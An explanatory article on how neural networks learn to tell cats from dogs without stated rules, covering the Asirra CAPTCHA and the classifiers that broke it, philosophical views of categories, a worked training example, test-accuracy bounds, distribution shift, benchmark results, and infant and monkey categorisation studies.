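# Telling Cats from Dogs Without Written Rules: What Neural Networks Learn and What Interpretability Can Recover

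## Why no one could write the rule for telling cats from dogs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "cat" or "dog". The best classifiers are neural networks, whose answers depend on a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts using labelled examples. Nobody tells the network what a cat looks like, yet it learns to sort cats from dogs very well, and its makers cannot say how. Researchers disagree about whether what the network has learned is reliable, how it compares with the rules people can state, and whether anyone can recover it from the numbers. Cats and dogs suit these questions because almost everyone can tell them apart without being able to explain how.

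Programs were once so bad at telling cats from dogs that a security test relied on it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle on a website meant to let people through and stop automated programs. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed one that shows twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asks the visitor to pick out the cats. The photographs came from a database of about three million at Petfinder, a site that finds homes for homeless pets. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. (*Four-Dimensional Usability Investigation of Image CAPTCHA* (2016) reports more than 300 participants.) If mistakes on the twelve photographs are independent, a person gets about one photograph in 3,000 wrong.

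Elson and colleagues expected that, barring a major advance in machine vision, a program would have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing. But a program that tosses a coin for each of the twelve photographs gets them all right once in 2^12 = 4,096 attempts. The estimate therefore cannot describe a single challenge alone, and presumably includes extra safeguards. The patent application *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009) describes one such safeguard. The site keeps a stock of tokens for each internet address and removes one for each answer. Once the stock runs out, the site treats even a correct answer as wrong, so the visitor has to pass twice within a short run of attempts. This takes a person an extra half a minute and makes a guesser far less likely to pass.

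In an informal poll, computer-vision experts thought that classifying single photographs with better than 60% accuracy would be difficult without a major advance, according to the description of a sample of the Asirra pictures on Hugging Face, an online repository of datasets and models. At 60% per photograph, a program would classify all 12 photographs in the test correctly with probability 0.6^12, or about 1 in 459. Asirra's designers tried a classifier that compared how much of each colour the pictures contained, and it reached 56.9% accuracy, according to *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009).

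The experts' guess did not last long. In 2008 Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, described a classifier that got 82.7% of the photographs right. To pass the test it has to be right twelve times running. If its errors are independent, the chance is 0.827 to the 12th power, which repeated squaring makes easy to check:

- 0.827^2 ≈ 0.684
- 0.827^4 ≈ 0.468
- 0.827^8 ≈ 0.219
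- 0.827^12 = 0.827^8 × 0.827^4 ≈ 0.102

That is 10.2%. Golle reports 10.3%, and rounding in the 82.7% is enough to explain the difference. A success rate of about one in ten is plenty for a spammer, who can keep trying.

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues explain how the classifier worked. For colour, it cut each picture into a grid of cells and noted which colours appeared in each cell, ignoring how much of each there was. That alone gave 77.1%. For texture, it held a collection of tiny tiles, five pixels by five, and measured how far the picture was from each of them, which gave 80.4%. A support-vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two labelled groups, then learned from 8,000 photographs how to use these measurements, and the two sets together reached 82.7%. There is no ear in any of this, and no whisker or tail. Golle chose what to measure, and the training procedure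 settled how much each measurement should count. (Hernandez-Castro and colleagues themselves beat chance using only properties of the image files, with no image recognition at all.)

By 2015 programs had nearly solved the task, though still nobody had written the rule. *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) cites a top score of 98.914% on the Asirra pictures in a public contest, from an entry that used a ready-made neural network library called OverFeat. By the same arithmetic, that entry would pass the twelve-photograph test about 88% of the time.

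### Trying to write it by hand

An explicit rule for a category is a criterion that one person can write down and another person or a program can apply. A reasonable first draft for cats would be pointed ears, a short muzzle, and pupils that narrow to vertical slits.

The draft's clause about ears fails for both cats and dogs. The Scottish Fold is a cat, but its ears bend forward and lie flat against its head, so the rule excludes it. The German shepherd is a dog with ears as pointed as any cat's. The muzzle clause also fails, since a pug has almost no muzzle and an Oriental Shorthair, which is a cat, has a long, wedge-shaped face. Requiring both features does not help much. The French bulldog has erect ears and a face about as flat as a Persian cat's, so it meets both requirements unless the programmer can say exactly how pointed an ear has to be. The pupil clause is the most accurate description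 of the animals, because dogs have round pupils, but it still fails on photographs. A cat's pupils open until they are nearly round in dim light, and a cat that is asleep or facing away shows no pupils at all.

The obvious way to fix the rule that a cat's ears must stand up is to add an exception for breeds like the Scottish Fold. But then the program has to recognise a Scottish Fold, and identifying a breed is harder than telling a cat from a dog. In *Cats and Dogs*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues measured how much harder. They collected 7,349 photographs of 37 breeds, 12 of cats and 25 of dogs, and built models that combined the shape of the face with the look of the fur. Their best model told cats from dogs with 95.37% accuracy but named the right breed only about 59% of the time.

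A worse problem with the draft is that it uses the word "ear", when a program receives only pixel values. *On Binary Classification with Single-Layer Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the average Asirra photograph is 360 pixels high and 404 wide. Each pixel has three colour values, so the program starts from about 436,000 numbers. Someone has to say which patterns in those numbers count as an ear, including ears seen from the front, from the side, in shade, and on a black cat against a black sofa. "Pointed ear" therefore needs a definition as much as "cat" did, and that definition is not obviously easier to write.

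Parkhi and colleagues came about as close to a written description of shape as anyone working on this test. They used an existing design, the deformable part model, which has one coarse template for the whole object, connected by imaginary springs to eight finer templates for its parts. The program slides the templates over the picture to find a placement that matches well without stretching the springs too far. On a standard detection benchmark, the design scored 54% for bicycles but only 31.7% for cats and 22.1% for dogs, on a measure that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms. It did worse on cats and dogs because they curl up and stretch out into too many shapes for nine templates to match reliably.

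So Parkhi and colleagues gave up on bodies and modelled faces, which hold their shape. Their face model reached 92.9% on Asirra, which they estimated gave it a 42% chance of passing in a single try. People wrote only the model's general structure, deciding that it should have parts joined by springs and should look at the face. The program learned the details of a cat's face from photographs in which annotators had drawn a box around each head.

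### Categories without definitions

The draft rule failed as a classical definition, which gives conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A condition is necessary if every member of the category meets it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if nothing outside the category meets them all. "Even number" has such a definition, since a whole number is even if and only if it is divisible by two. Pointed ears are not necessary for being a cat, because the Scottish Fold has folded ears, and erect ears and a flat face are not sufficient, because the French bulldog has both. One counterexample of either kind refutes a definition, and domestic breeding has long produced them.

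Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many ordinary categories never had such a definition. His example was games. Some have no winner, some depend on luck rather than skill, and a child throwing a ball at a wall plays alone. He found no feature common to all games, only a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that recur in different combinations across the members of a family. He called this family resemblance.

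In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested a related idea in experiments. People rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions does not explain this, because everything that meets the conditions meets them equally. Rosch proposed that people organise categories around prototypes, the clearest cases, and judge other things by how closely they resemble these prototypes.

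Both ideas suggest a different form for the rule. Rather than requiring every clause, it could add up points:

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn > t

Each x records how strongly the picture shows some property, each w is the weight that property carries, and the answer is "cat" when the total passes the threshold t. A Scottish Fold loses points for its ears but makes them up on its nose and paws, while a French bulldog gains points for its ears but loses them on its jaw and chest. No single feature has to be present, so one odd breed no longer makes the rule fail. But someone still has to choose the properties and set the weights, and people who easily tell cats from dogs cannot work out their own weights by thinking about it. Golle's classifier learned its weights from labelled examples. Neural networks learn both the weights and the properties that way.

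"Cat" does have a definition. Biology offers a short, explicit rule that any competent laboratory can apply: check the animal's ancestry or sequence its genome. No breed of dog passes that test, even if it has a flat face like a cat's. A nearly hairless Sphynx is a poor example of a cat but still fully a cat, because descent, unlike resemblance, is not a matter of degree, except in hybrids with wild species.

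But a photograph doesn't show an animal's ancestry or genome, so the claim that no one could write the rule applies only to rules that start from pixels. Visible features are evidence of an animal's species, as a rash is evidence of measles, and that evidence can be strong in one collection of photographs and weak in another. The labels in Asirra came from volunteers at animal shelters, who had sorted the pictures by species. Presumably many of them had met the animals and weren't relying on pixels alone.

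### What it means to follow a rule

People say both that a network "follows a rule" and that it contains no rule. Both claims can be true because "follows a rule" has several meanings.

In the weakest sense, following a rule means only behaving in a way that fits it. The designers of Asirra mention a tester's four-year-old who asked several times to "play the cat and dog game again", in the passage that Hugging Face reproduces. If the child clicked on the cats and left the dogs alone, the child's behaviour fitted the rule "choose the members of the cat species", even if the child knew nothing about species. But any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, as Wittgenstein argued in the same book. If all the cats in a set of twelve photographs happened to be indoors and all the dogs outside, the same clicks would also fit "choose the animals that are indoors", and only more photographs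 could distinguish the two rules.

A stronger sense concerns the internal process that produces the behaviour. Golle's classifier matched colours and small tiles of texture, while Parkhi and colleagues' model matched faces. If both accuracies held on the same photographs, the two programs would both be right on at least 75.6% of them (82.7 + 92.9 − 100), but by different means. Someone who saw only those shared right answers could not tell which program had produced them.

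In the most demanding sense, a system has a rule only if it can state it. Being able to state a rule is separate from having a process that tells cats from dogs. The four-year-old has some process but probably cannot describe it. A veterinarian can state the genetic criterion, but no veterinarian uses it to recognise a cat across the street.

Interpretability is the attempt to describe, in terms people can understand, the internal process that produces a trained system's answers. A description can be sensible and still be wrong about the system. Suppose a network answers "cat" and someone explains that the animal has pointed ears. The ears may be there, and they may be good evidence, even though the network was responding to a sofa in the photo. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produces the network's answer, whether or not the answer is correct or the explanation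 convinces anyone. Researchers can test this by changing the photo. If the ears produced the answer, altering them should tend to change it, and replacing the sofa with a lawn should not.

A network's learned rule is whatever in the trained network makes it answer "cat" to some inputs and "dog" to others. Researchers disagree about what a fully faithful account of that rule would show. Some expect a sound rule that is too long for anyone to state. Others expect one that relies on cues that accompany the animal but aren't part of it, such as a sofa, and that fails on photographs without those cues. Some researchers think people can read the rule from the trained network by working out what its internal parts compute and how they combine. Others argue that engineers should instead design classifiers whose rules people can read from the start.

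## How a network draws a boundary from labelled photographs

The weights in a rule that adds up points can come from training. A computer starts with arbitrary weights, scores some labelled photographs, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps, often millions of times.

A neural network is built from artificial neurons. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* describes an artificial neuron as a mathematical function that takes in several numbers and puts out one. It adds up weighted inputs as the points rule does, but instead of using a threshold, it adds an adjustable number, called the bias, that favours "cat" or "dog" regardless of the inputs. The name comes from biology, and Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, trace research on these networks to the observation that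 human intelligence emerges from many simple neurons that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

### One training step by hand

Suppose someone has already measured two things about each animal on a scale from 0 to 1: how pointed its ears are (x1) and how long its muzzle is (x2). The training set has one cat, at (0.9, 0.2), and one dog, at (0.3, 0.8). Both weights and the bias start at zero. The neuron computes a score:

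z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the animal is a cat. With all the weights at zero, both animals score 0 and get a probability of 0.5.

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how bad an answer is. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.693 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss. Here the loss is 0.693 for each animal.

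The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, each measuring how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. For this combination of score, probability and loss, the gradient is (p − y)·x, where y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

- Cat: (0.5 − 1) × (0.9, 0.2) = (−0.45, −0.10)
- Dog: (0.5 − 0) × (0.3, 0.8) = (0.15, 0.40)
- Mean of the two: (−0.15, 0.15)

The two contributions to the bias's gradient, −0.5 and 0.5, cancel, so the bias stays at zero. The weights move against the gradient, and the programmer scales the step with a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the new weights are (0.15, −0.15). The cat now scores 0.15 × 0.9 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.105, and the dog scores 0.15 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 0.8 = −0.075. Both answers are narrowly correct, since the probability of being a cat is 52.6% for the cat and 48.1% for the dog. The mean loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.649.

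The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier's answer changes. This happens where the score, 0.15·x1 − 0.15·x2, is zero, so the boundary is the line x1 = x2. The learned rule is "call it a cat if its ears are more pointed than its muzzle is long". No one wrote that rule, and it's not a very good one. It classifies a French bulldog at (0.9, 0.1) as a cat, with a score of 0.12, which is higher than the cat's score.

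Further training steps on the same two animals leave the bulldog misclassified. Training with cross-entropy keeps adjusting the neuron even when its answers are right, because a probability of 52.6% still leaves plenty of loss to remove. Quanta Magazine's simplified account describes adjustments for wrong answers. The second step here has a gradient of about (−0.141, 0.145), nearly as large as the first. The weights grow and the classifier becomes more confident, but the line moves only a little and the bulldog stays on the wrong side.

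Adding the bulldog to the training set, labelled "dog", would eventually fix that one case, since a straight line can split three points any way unless they lie in a row. But a cat with equally erect ears and an equally flat face would have the same two numbers as the bulldog. No line or curve could separate them, so the classifier would need a different measurement to tell them apart.

With better measurements, two numbers per photograph can be enough to tell most cats from dogs. Parkhi and colleagues ran a cat-face detector and a dog-face detector over each photograph, kept only the strongest response from each, and trained a linear rule on that pair of scores. The rule classified 94.21% of their test photographs correctly, with the two detectors doing nearly all the difficult work.

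### From two measurements to raw pixels

Take away the hand-chosen features, and the inputs are pixel values. The obvious thing to try is the same linear rule with one weight per pixel, and a short argument shows that it can't work in general. Let each pixel value run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A photographic negative replaces every value x with 1 − x. If you add the rule's score for a photograph to its score for the negative, the pixel values cancel and leave

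w1 + w2 + … + wn + 2b

which is the same total for every photograph. People can still recognise a cat in a negative, so a correct rule has to give both versions of a cat a positive score, which makes the total positive. It has to give both versions of a dog a negative score, which makes the total negative. The total can't be both, whatever the weights are.

A black cat on a white rug and a white cat on a black rug are nearly photographic negatives of each other, so a single set of pixel weights has trouble recognising both. Position also causes trouble because each weight applies to a fixed spot in the frame. If the cat moves a hand's width to the left, its ears land on weights that were tuned for something else.

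Convolutional layers deal with position by reusing weights. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three, that the layer applies at every location in the picture. If each row of the filter reads −1, 0, 1, the weighted sum of pixel values is zero on a patch of even brightness. With black as 0 and white as 1, the sum is 3 where the picture goes from black on the left to white on the right, and −3 where it goes from white to black. The filter therefore detects vertical edges anywhere in the picture with the same nine weights.

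Stacking such layers can do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, and the argument about negatives still applies. So networks put a simple non-linear step between the layers. A common choice, the rectifier, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose one filter gives 3 for a dark-to-light edge and its mirror-image filter gives −3. After the rectifier, these become 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In the photographic negative, they become 0 and 3, which also add up to 3. The sum therefore detects the edge whichever side is darker, which no linear rule on pixels could do.

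The next layer takes these edge measurements as input. One of its filters might respond where two slanting edges meet, as they do at the tip of an ear, or where many short parallel edges sit close together, as they do in fur. Each later layer combines the results over a wider area. In trained networks, the first layer usually detects edges and patches of colour, the middle layers respond to textures and simple shapes, and the later layers respond to larger patterns such as eyes and snouts. Engineers choose the number of layers and the size of the filters. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, using the same kind of step as the worked example. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed, and then every weight moves a little against its gradient.

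FastML's *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes an entry in the public contest on the Asirra photographs. Like the winner, FastML used the ready-made OverFeat network, which turns a square photograph into 4,096 numbers near the end of the network. A wide photograph produces several sets of 4,096, one for each window of the picture, and FastML kept the largest value of each number across the windows. This operation, called max-pooling, keeps the strength of the best match but discards its location. FastML then trained simple classifiers, mostly linear ones, on the 4,096 numbers. The linear classifiers work the same way as the ear-and-muzzle rule, but use 4,096 learned features instead of two chosen ones.

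Researchers now use this arrangement as a standard test of how good a network's features are. They freeze the network's weights and train a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on its outputs. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), the layer produces one score for each of 1,000 categories. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training lowers a weighted form of the cross-entropy loss. With only two categories, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

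### The boundary in pixel space

With two features, the boundary was a line on a flat sheet, and with three it would be a surface in three-dimensional space. Quanta Magazine extends this to a grey picture of 50 by 50 pixels, which has 2,500 values and is therefore one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size, whether of a cat or a coffee cup, is a point in this space. The average Asirra photograph is in colour and needs a space of about 436,000 dimensions.

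A trained network computes a score f(x) for every point x in this space, and the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This surface has one dimension fewer than the space around it. If the network uses rectifiers, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and a large network can have a huge number of these pieces. The same boundary is flat in the space of the last layer's features. The bends in the original space come from the earlier layers, which map cat photographs with quite different pixels to points on the same side of the flat boundary.

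Training photographs cover almost none of this space. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256^2,500 possible pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, a number with more than 6,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, but the network still classifies each one as a cat or a dog. The labels determine which side of the boundary each training photograph should be on. Between those photographs, the boundary's position depends on the network's design, the arbitrary starting weights and the details of training. Two networks that classify every training photograph the same way can therefore classify a new one differently.

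When FastML looked at the contest's test images on which its classifiers disagreed the most, four were placeholders that read "no photo available". They contained no animal, but a classifier still had to label each one as a cat or a dog.

### What a test score guarantees

Someone who calls a classifier reliable might mean that it will do as well on new photographs as on the test photographs, provided the new ones come from the same source. A shelter that buys new cameras needs more, since its photographs will change. The owner of a black cat needs the classifier to work on black cats, and high average accuracy can hide a failure on them. A website that uses the classifier for security needs it to give correct answers despite deliberate tampering. Only reliability on new photographs from the same source has a simple mathematical guarantee.

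The guarantee depends on keeping some labelled photographs out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split between training data and test data as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Without it, a program could score 100% by memorising the training photographs, even if it guessed at random on new ones.

Suppose a tester draws n test photographs at random from some source, independently of one another, and the classifier was finished before anyone looked at them. Let its true accuracy be the share it would get right over the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from probability theory, puts the chance that the test accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

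ε = sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.69. With 10,000 photographs, ε is the square root of 3.69/20,000, which is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that scores 98% on such a test very probably classifies correctly between 96.6% and 99.4% of all the photographs in that source. Halving the margin requires four times as many photographs.

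The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works. It holds for a linear rule with two weights and for a network with billions, and the tester doesn't need to understand either. This is a large part of why engineers are willing to use classifiers whose rules nobody can state.

The requirement that the classifier be finished before testing matters because people tend to try many versions and report the best. If 215 contestants each submit one finished classifier and the margin has to hold for all of them at once, δ shrinks to δ/215. For 10,000 photographs, the margin then grows from 1.4 to 2.1 points. This is a small increase, but the calculation assumes that nobody used the test results to design the next attempt. Hardt notes the criticism that, over time, researchers may fit their models to the quirks of a popular test.

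Published protocols differ in whether they use the test photographs to choose the learning rate. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) chooses the rate for each linear probe through a trial on 10% of the training photographs, without using the official test photographs. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* tries several learning rates and reports the best result on the same ImageNet validation photographs used for the final score. With five candidates and 50,000 photographs, this widens the margin only from about 0.6 to 0.7 points. It would matter more on a test with a few hundred photographs.

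### When the photographs come from somewhere else

The bound holds only for photographs drawn from the same source as the test set. It doesn't account for distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. Testing on ten million more photographs from the old source wouldn't make the bound apply to photographs from a new one.

A classifier's accuracy can fall sharply when the mixture of photographs changes. Suppose a classifier gets 99.5% of daytime photographs right and 60% of night-time ones. If 2% of the test photographs were taken at night, its test accuracy is 0.98 × 99.5 + 0.02 × 60, or about 98.7%. If someone then connects it to a garden camera that takes half its pictures at night, its accuracy drops to about 79.8%, even though the classifier is the same and the original test was accurate.

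Parkhi and colleagues tested this by training the face-shape model on their own collection and running it, with no further training, on 24,990 photographs from Asirra. Their collection came from pet-owner websites, Flickr and Google Images, and their annotators had removed any photographs that were grey, badly lit or poorly centred, or that showed a pet wearing clothes. Accuracy fell only from 94.21% to 92.9%, perhaps because faces look much the same in both collections.

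Other shifts reduce accuracy much more. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image network from Meta, includes a test that groups results by income and region. The network got 90.9% right in the highest income group and 69.6% in the lowest, and 90.7% for Europe against 76.7% for Africa. The test isn't about cats and dogs, and the gaps alone don't show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar scenes and how much from harder photographs. But they show that an overall average can be a poor guide to accuracy for a particular group of users. How well cat-and-dog classifiers work on new kinds of photographs depends on which cues they have learned.

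### Accuracy since 2008

Golle's 82.7% was still the figure to beat when Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, announced one using the Asirra photographs. Lopez (2013), in *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs*, reported that the contest opened on 25 September 2013 and would run until 1 February 2014, with a $76 donation to an animal charity as first prize. Contestants received 25,000 labelled photographs and had to label another 12,500. By 11 October, the leading entry had scored 96.7% and the runner-up 85.7%. The wide gap led Lopez to question the leader's methods, and one Kaggle member complained that the contest would become about catching cheaters.

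The final result made high scores look less suspicious. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% accuracy using OverFeat, a library he had written during his doctorate, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). His error rate was about one-sixteenth that of Golle's classifier. The second-place entry seems to have used features from DeCaf, a similar network from Berkeley.

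Most of that learning happened before the contest. FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network* explains that the published versions of both networks had first learned from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. The version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories includes more than a hundred breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, so the networks already had features suited to telling cats from dogs. FastML's classifiers, which used these features, scored between 97% and 98% on photographs held back from training, and a vote among nine of them placed eighth out of 215 in the contest.

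Later, the same approach took very little effort. In Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, a rented computer took just under 23 minutes to extract features from all 25,000 labelled photographs and 36 seconds to train a linear classifier on those features. The classifier got 98.89% right, but Microsoft tested it on a quarter of the labelled photographs rather than on the contest's own test set. The title's claim of second place is therefore a little generous, and Microsoft acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

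Recent work mostly uses Oxford-IIIT Pets, the collection that Parkhi and colleagues built, and reports results on the harder task of identifying which of 37 breeds a photograph shows. A correct breed implies the correct species, so a model's cat-or-dog score on the same photographs is at least as high as its breed score. It is probably higher, because many mistakes are between breeds of the same species. For example, Parkhi and colleagues' model mistook some Bengal cats for Egyptian Maus and some English Setters for English Cocker Spaniels.

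Srivastava and Sharma (2024), in *OmniVec2*, claim the highest figure in this table for their own network. They adapted it to the Pets photographs, whereas the figures from *DINOv3* come from linear probes on frozen features.

| Model | Right breed out of 37 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape and fur | about 59% | Parkhi and colleagues |
| Omnivore | 95.1% | Srivastava and Sharma |
| DINOv3 network | 97.0% | *DINOv3* |
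| SigLIP | 98.7% | *DINOv3* |
| PE-core | 98.7% | *DINOv3* |
| OmniVec2 | 99.3% | Srivastava and Sharma |

DINOv3's 97.0% is in some ways the most surprising of these results. SigLIP and PE-core learned from pictures paired with text, but DINOv3 learned its features from pictures alone and needed breed labels only for the final linear boundary. Features good enough to separate 37 breeds can therefore come from training without any text or labels identifying breeds, or even cats and dogs.

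The differences at the top of the table should be read with caution. For a test set of 3,669 photographs, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 2.2 points, which is wider than the gap between 98.7% and 99.3%. That bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the usual normal approximation gives about 0.3 points for accuracies near 99%, so the gap may well be real. However, the photographs have been on the public web for years, and networks that learn from web images may have been trained on some of them. If so, neither margin applies, because those photographs aren't new to the networks.

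At accuracies this high, wrong labels also become a problem. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks (2021)* compares 34 networks on ImageNet photographs whose original labels were wrong, and the networks rank very differently once the labels are corrected. An accuracy of 99.3% on Pets leaves about 26 answers marked wrong, but a few of them may be right. Parkhi and colleagues found that wrong breed labels were the most common fault in the photographs they collected, and some may remain even though their annotators checked every photograph.

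## The view that the learned rule is sound but too long to state

Nobody can state the rule by which a network with 99% accuracy tells cats from dogs. On one view, the rule is still sound, as the test scores indicate, but has too many parts for anyone to write down. Similarly, people can recognise a cat without being able to state how they do it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. His example was that people can recognize a friend's face among thousands of strangers without being able to say how. The police can get some of this knowledge out of a witness by offering a collection of drawn noses, mouths and chins to choose from, but the witness still cannot say how they match the features they remember to the drawings.

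Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has applied the same idea to machines. He has said in interviews that people cannot explain how they do most of what they do, and that asking them to explain makes them invent a story. He argues that if a simple rule could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. In a conversation with Neil deGrasse Tyson, transcribed by The Singju Post, he traces the disagreement to the 1950s. Some founders of AI thought reasoning was the essence of intelligence and wanted machines to derive conclusions from premises by rules, as people do in algebra, while others wanted to start from the brain.

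People may not use a rule even when they can state it. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which a large minority of people who could correctly define even numbers still classified numbers like 798 as odd. They seem to have judged by resemblance to typical even numbers rather than by the definition they gave, and 798 looks less typical than 400.

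### What infants learn in ninety seconds

Infants of three or four months can't state a rule or follow one they are told, so researchers infer what they have learned from their preference for looking at new things. *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy* (Mareschal, Quinn and French, 2000) describes a 1993 experiment in which infants saw twelve photographs of cats, two at a time, and then a new cat beside a new dog. They looked longer at the dog, so they had apparently formed a category that included the new cat and excluded the dog. Infants who had first seen twelve dogs showed no preference between a new dog and a new cat. They did prefer to look at a bird, so their category included cats but not birds.

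Mareschal and colleagues reproduced this asymmetry in an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to output a copy of its input. The input was ten measurements of each animal in the photographs, such as leg length, ear separation and nose width. The network had only eight units in the middle, so it had to use regularities in the animals it had seen to reproduce all ten measurements.

The mismatch between the network's input and output stands in for an infant's looking time. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, explain the comparison using the influential theory that an infant looks at a new thing until an internal representation matches it. The network also adjusts until its output matches its input, and a bigger mismatch takes more adjustment.

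Most of the asymmetry comes from the photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dogs' noses had a mean width of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.20, while the cats' had a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If widths within two standard deviations of the mean count as normal, the normal range is 0.13 to 0.93 for dogs and 0.10 to 0.38 for cats. The average cat's nose is therefore within the normal range for dogs, but the average dog's nose is much too wide for a cat. On all ten measurements together, 9 of the 18 cats could pass as dogs, but only 2 of the 18 dogs could pass as cats.

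The dogs also varied more than the cats, and that alone might have produced the result. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, separated the two explanations by choosing new photographs. In one set, the cats varied widely and the dogs looked similar, so the dogs' measurements mostly fell within the cats' range. In another, the dogs still varied more, but the two ranges overlapped very little. The researchers cut every animal out of its background and mounted it on white board, so the infants could not use the background as a clue. Each infant saw six pairs for 15 seconds each.

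| Photographs | Which animals varied more (ratio of variances) | Ranges of the measurements | After cats, looking at the new dog | After dogs, looking at the new cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Dogs (1.63) | Cats mostly inside dogs | Longer than at the new cat | No preference |
| Reversed set | Cats (3.12) | Dogs mostly inside cats | 56% of the time, no reliable preference | 73% of the time |
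| Separated set | Dogs (1.40) | Little overlap | 61% of the time | 63% of the time |

The autoencoder gave the same pattern as the infants on all three sets. In the separated set, the asymmetry disappeared even though the dogs varied more, so greater variety alone doesn't explain it. The asymmetry depended on whether one species' range contained the other's.

Each percentage comes from only twelve infants. The 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 45% to 67%, which includes the 61% that counted as a preference in the separated set. The difference between the 56% and the 73% is firmer evidence. Containment may not be the whole explanation, because *The importance of feature distribution and correlation* reports that whether the network reproduces the asymmetry depends on how the measurements correlate.

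Infants learn to tell cats from dogs without being given a rule. French and colleagues think they form these categories during the experiment, from the pictures alone. But *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* (Westermann and Mareschal, 2014) cites a study in which four-month-olds categorised cats and dogs differently depending on whether they had such pets at home.

The experiments with infants are good evidence that a category can come from examples without any stated rule, but weaker evidence that such a category is sound, since in the original experiment the infants' category of dogs included cats. They also show that researchers can discover part of a rule that the infants can't state. *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants* (Quinn and Eimas, 1996) reports that the face and the outline of the head were necessary and sufficient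 for infants to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) reports that infants did this from silhouettes alone.

### Brain cells that follow the boundary

In *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001), David Freedman and colleagues looked for a learned category inside the brain. They used a computer to blend pictures of three kinds of cat, including a cheetah and a housecat, with pictures of three breeds of dog. They controlled the proportions exactly and set the category boundary at one half. Two monkeys that had never encountered cats or dogs learned to sort these blends. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures separated by a delay and had to release a lever if they belonged to the same category. The monkeys were right about 90% of the time, even on pictures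 that were 60% one animal and 40% the other.

The researchers recorded from 395 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Of these, 253 became active while the monkey saw the first picture or waited for the second, and 82 of those responded differently to cats and dogs overall. One cell that fired more for dogs responded about equally to a pure dog and a 60% dog but less to a 60% cat, even though a 60% dog is closer to a 60% cat than to a pure dog.

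Freedman and colleagues then compared responses to pairs of pictures in all the cells that responded differently to individual pictures. If the responses depended only on how similar two pictures were, crossing the category boundary should add nothing, and the ratio of between-category to within-category differences in response should be about 1. The average ratio was 1.30 while the picture was visible and 1.49 during the wait.

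They then retrained one monkey on three new categories, each centred on one kind of cat and one breed of dog, such as the cheetah and the doberman. The monkey reached more than 85% accuracy. In 103 cells from the same region, the ratios for the old boundary were 1.13 and 0.96, neither reliably different from 1, and activity during the wait reflected the new categories. The evidence comes from one animal, but it suggests that the cells' activity depended on what the monkey had learned in training rather than on a natural division between cats and dogs.

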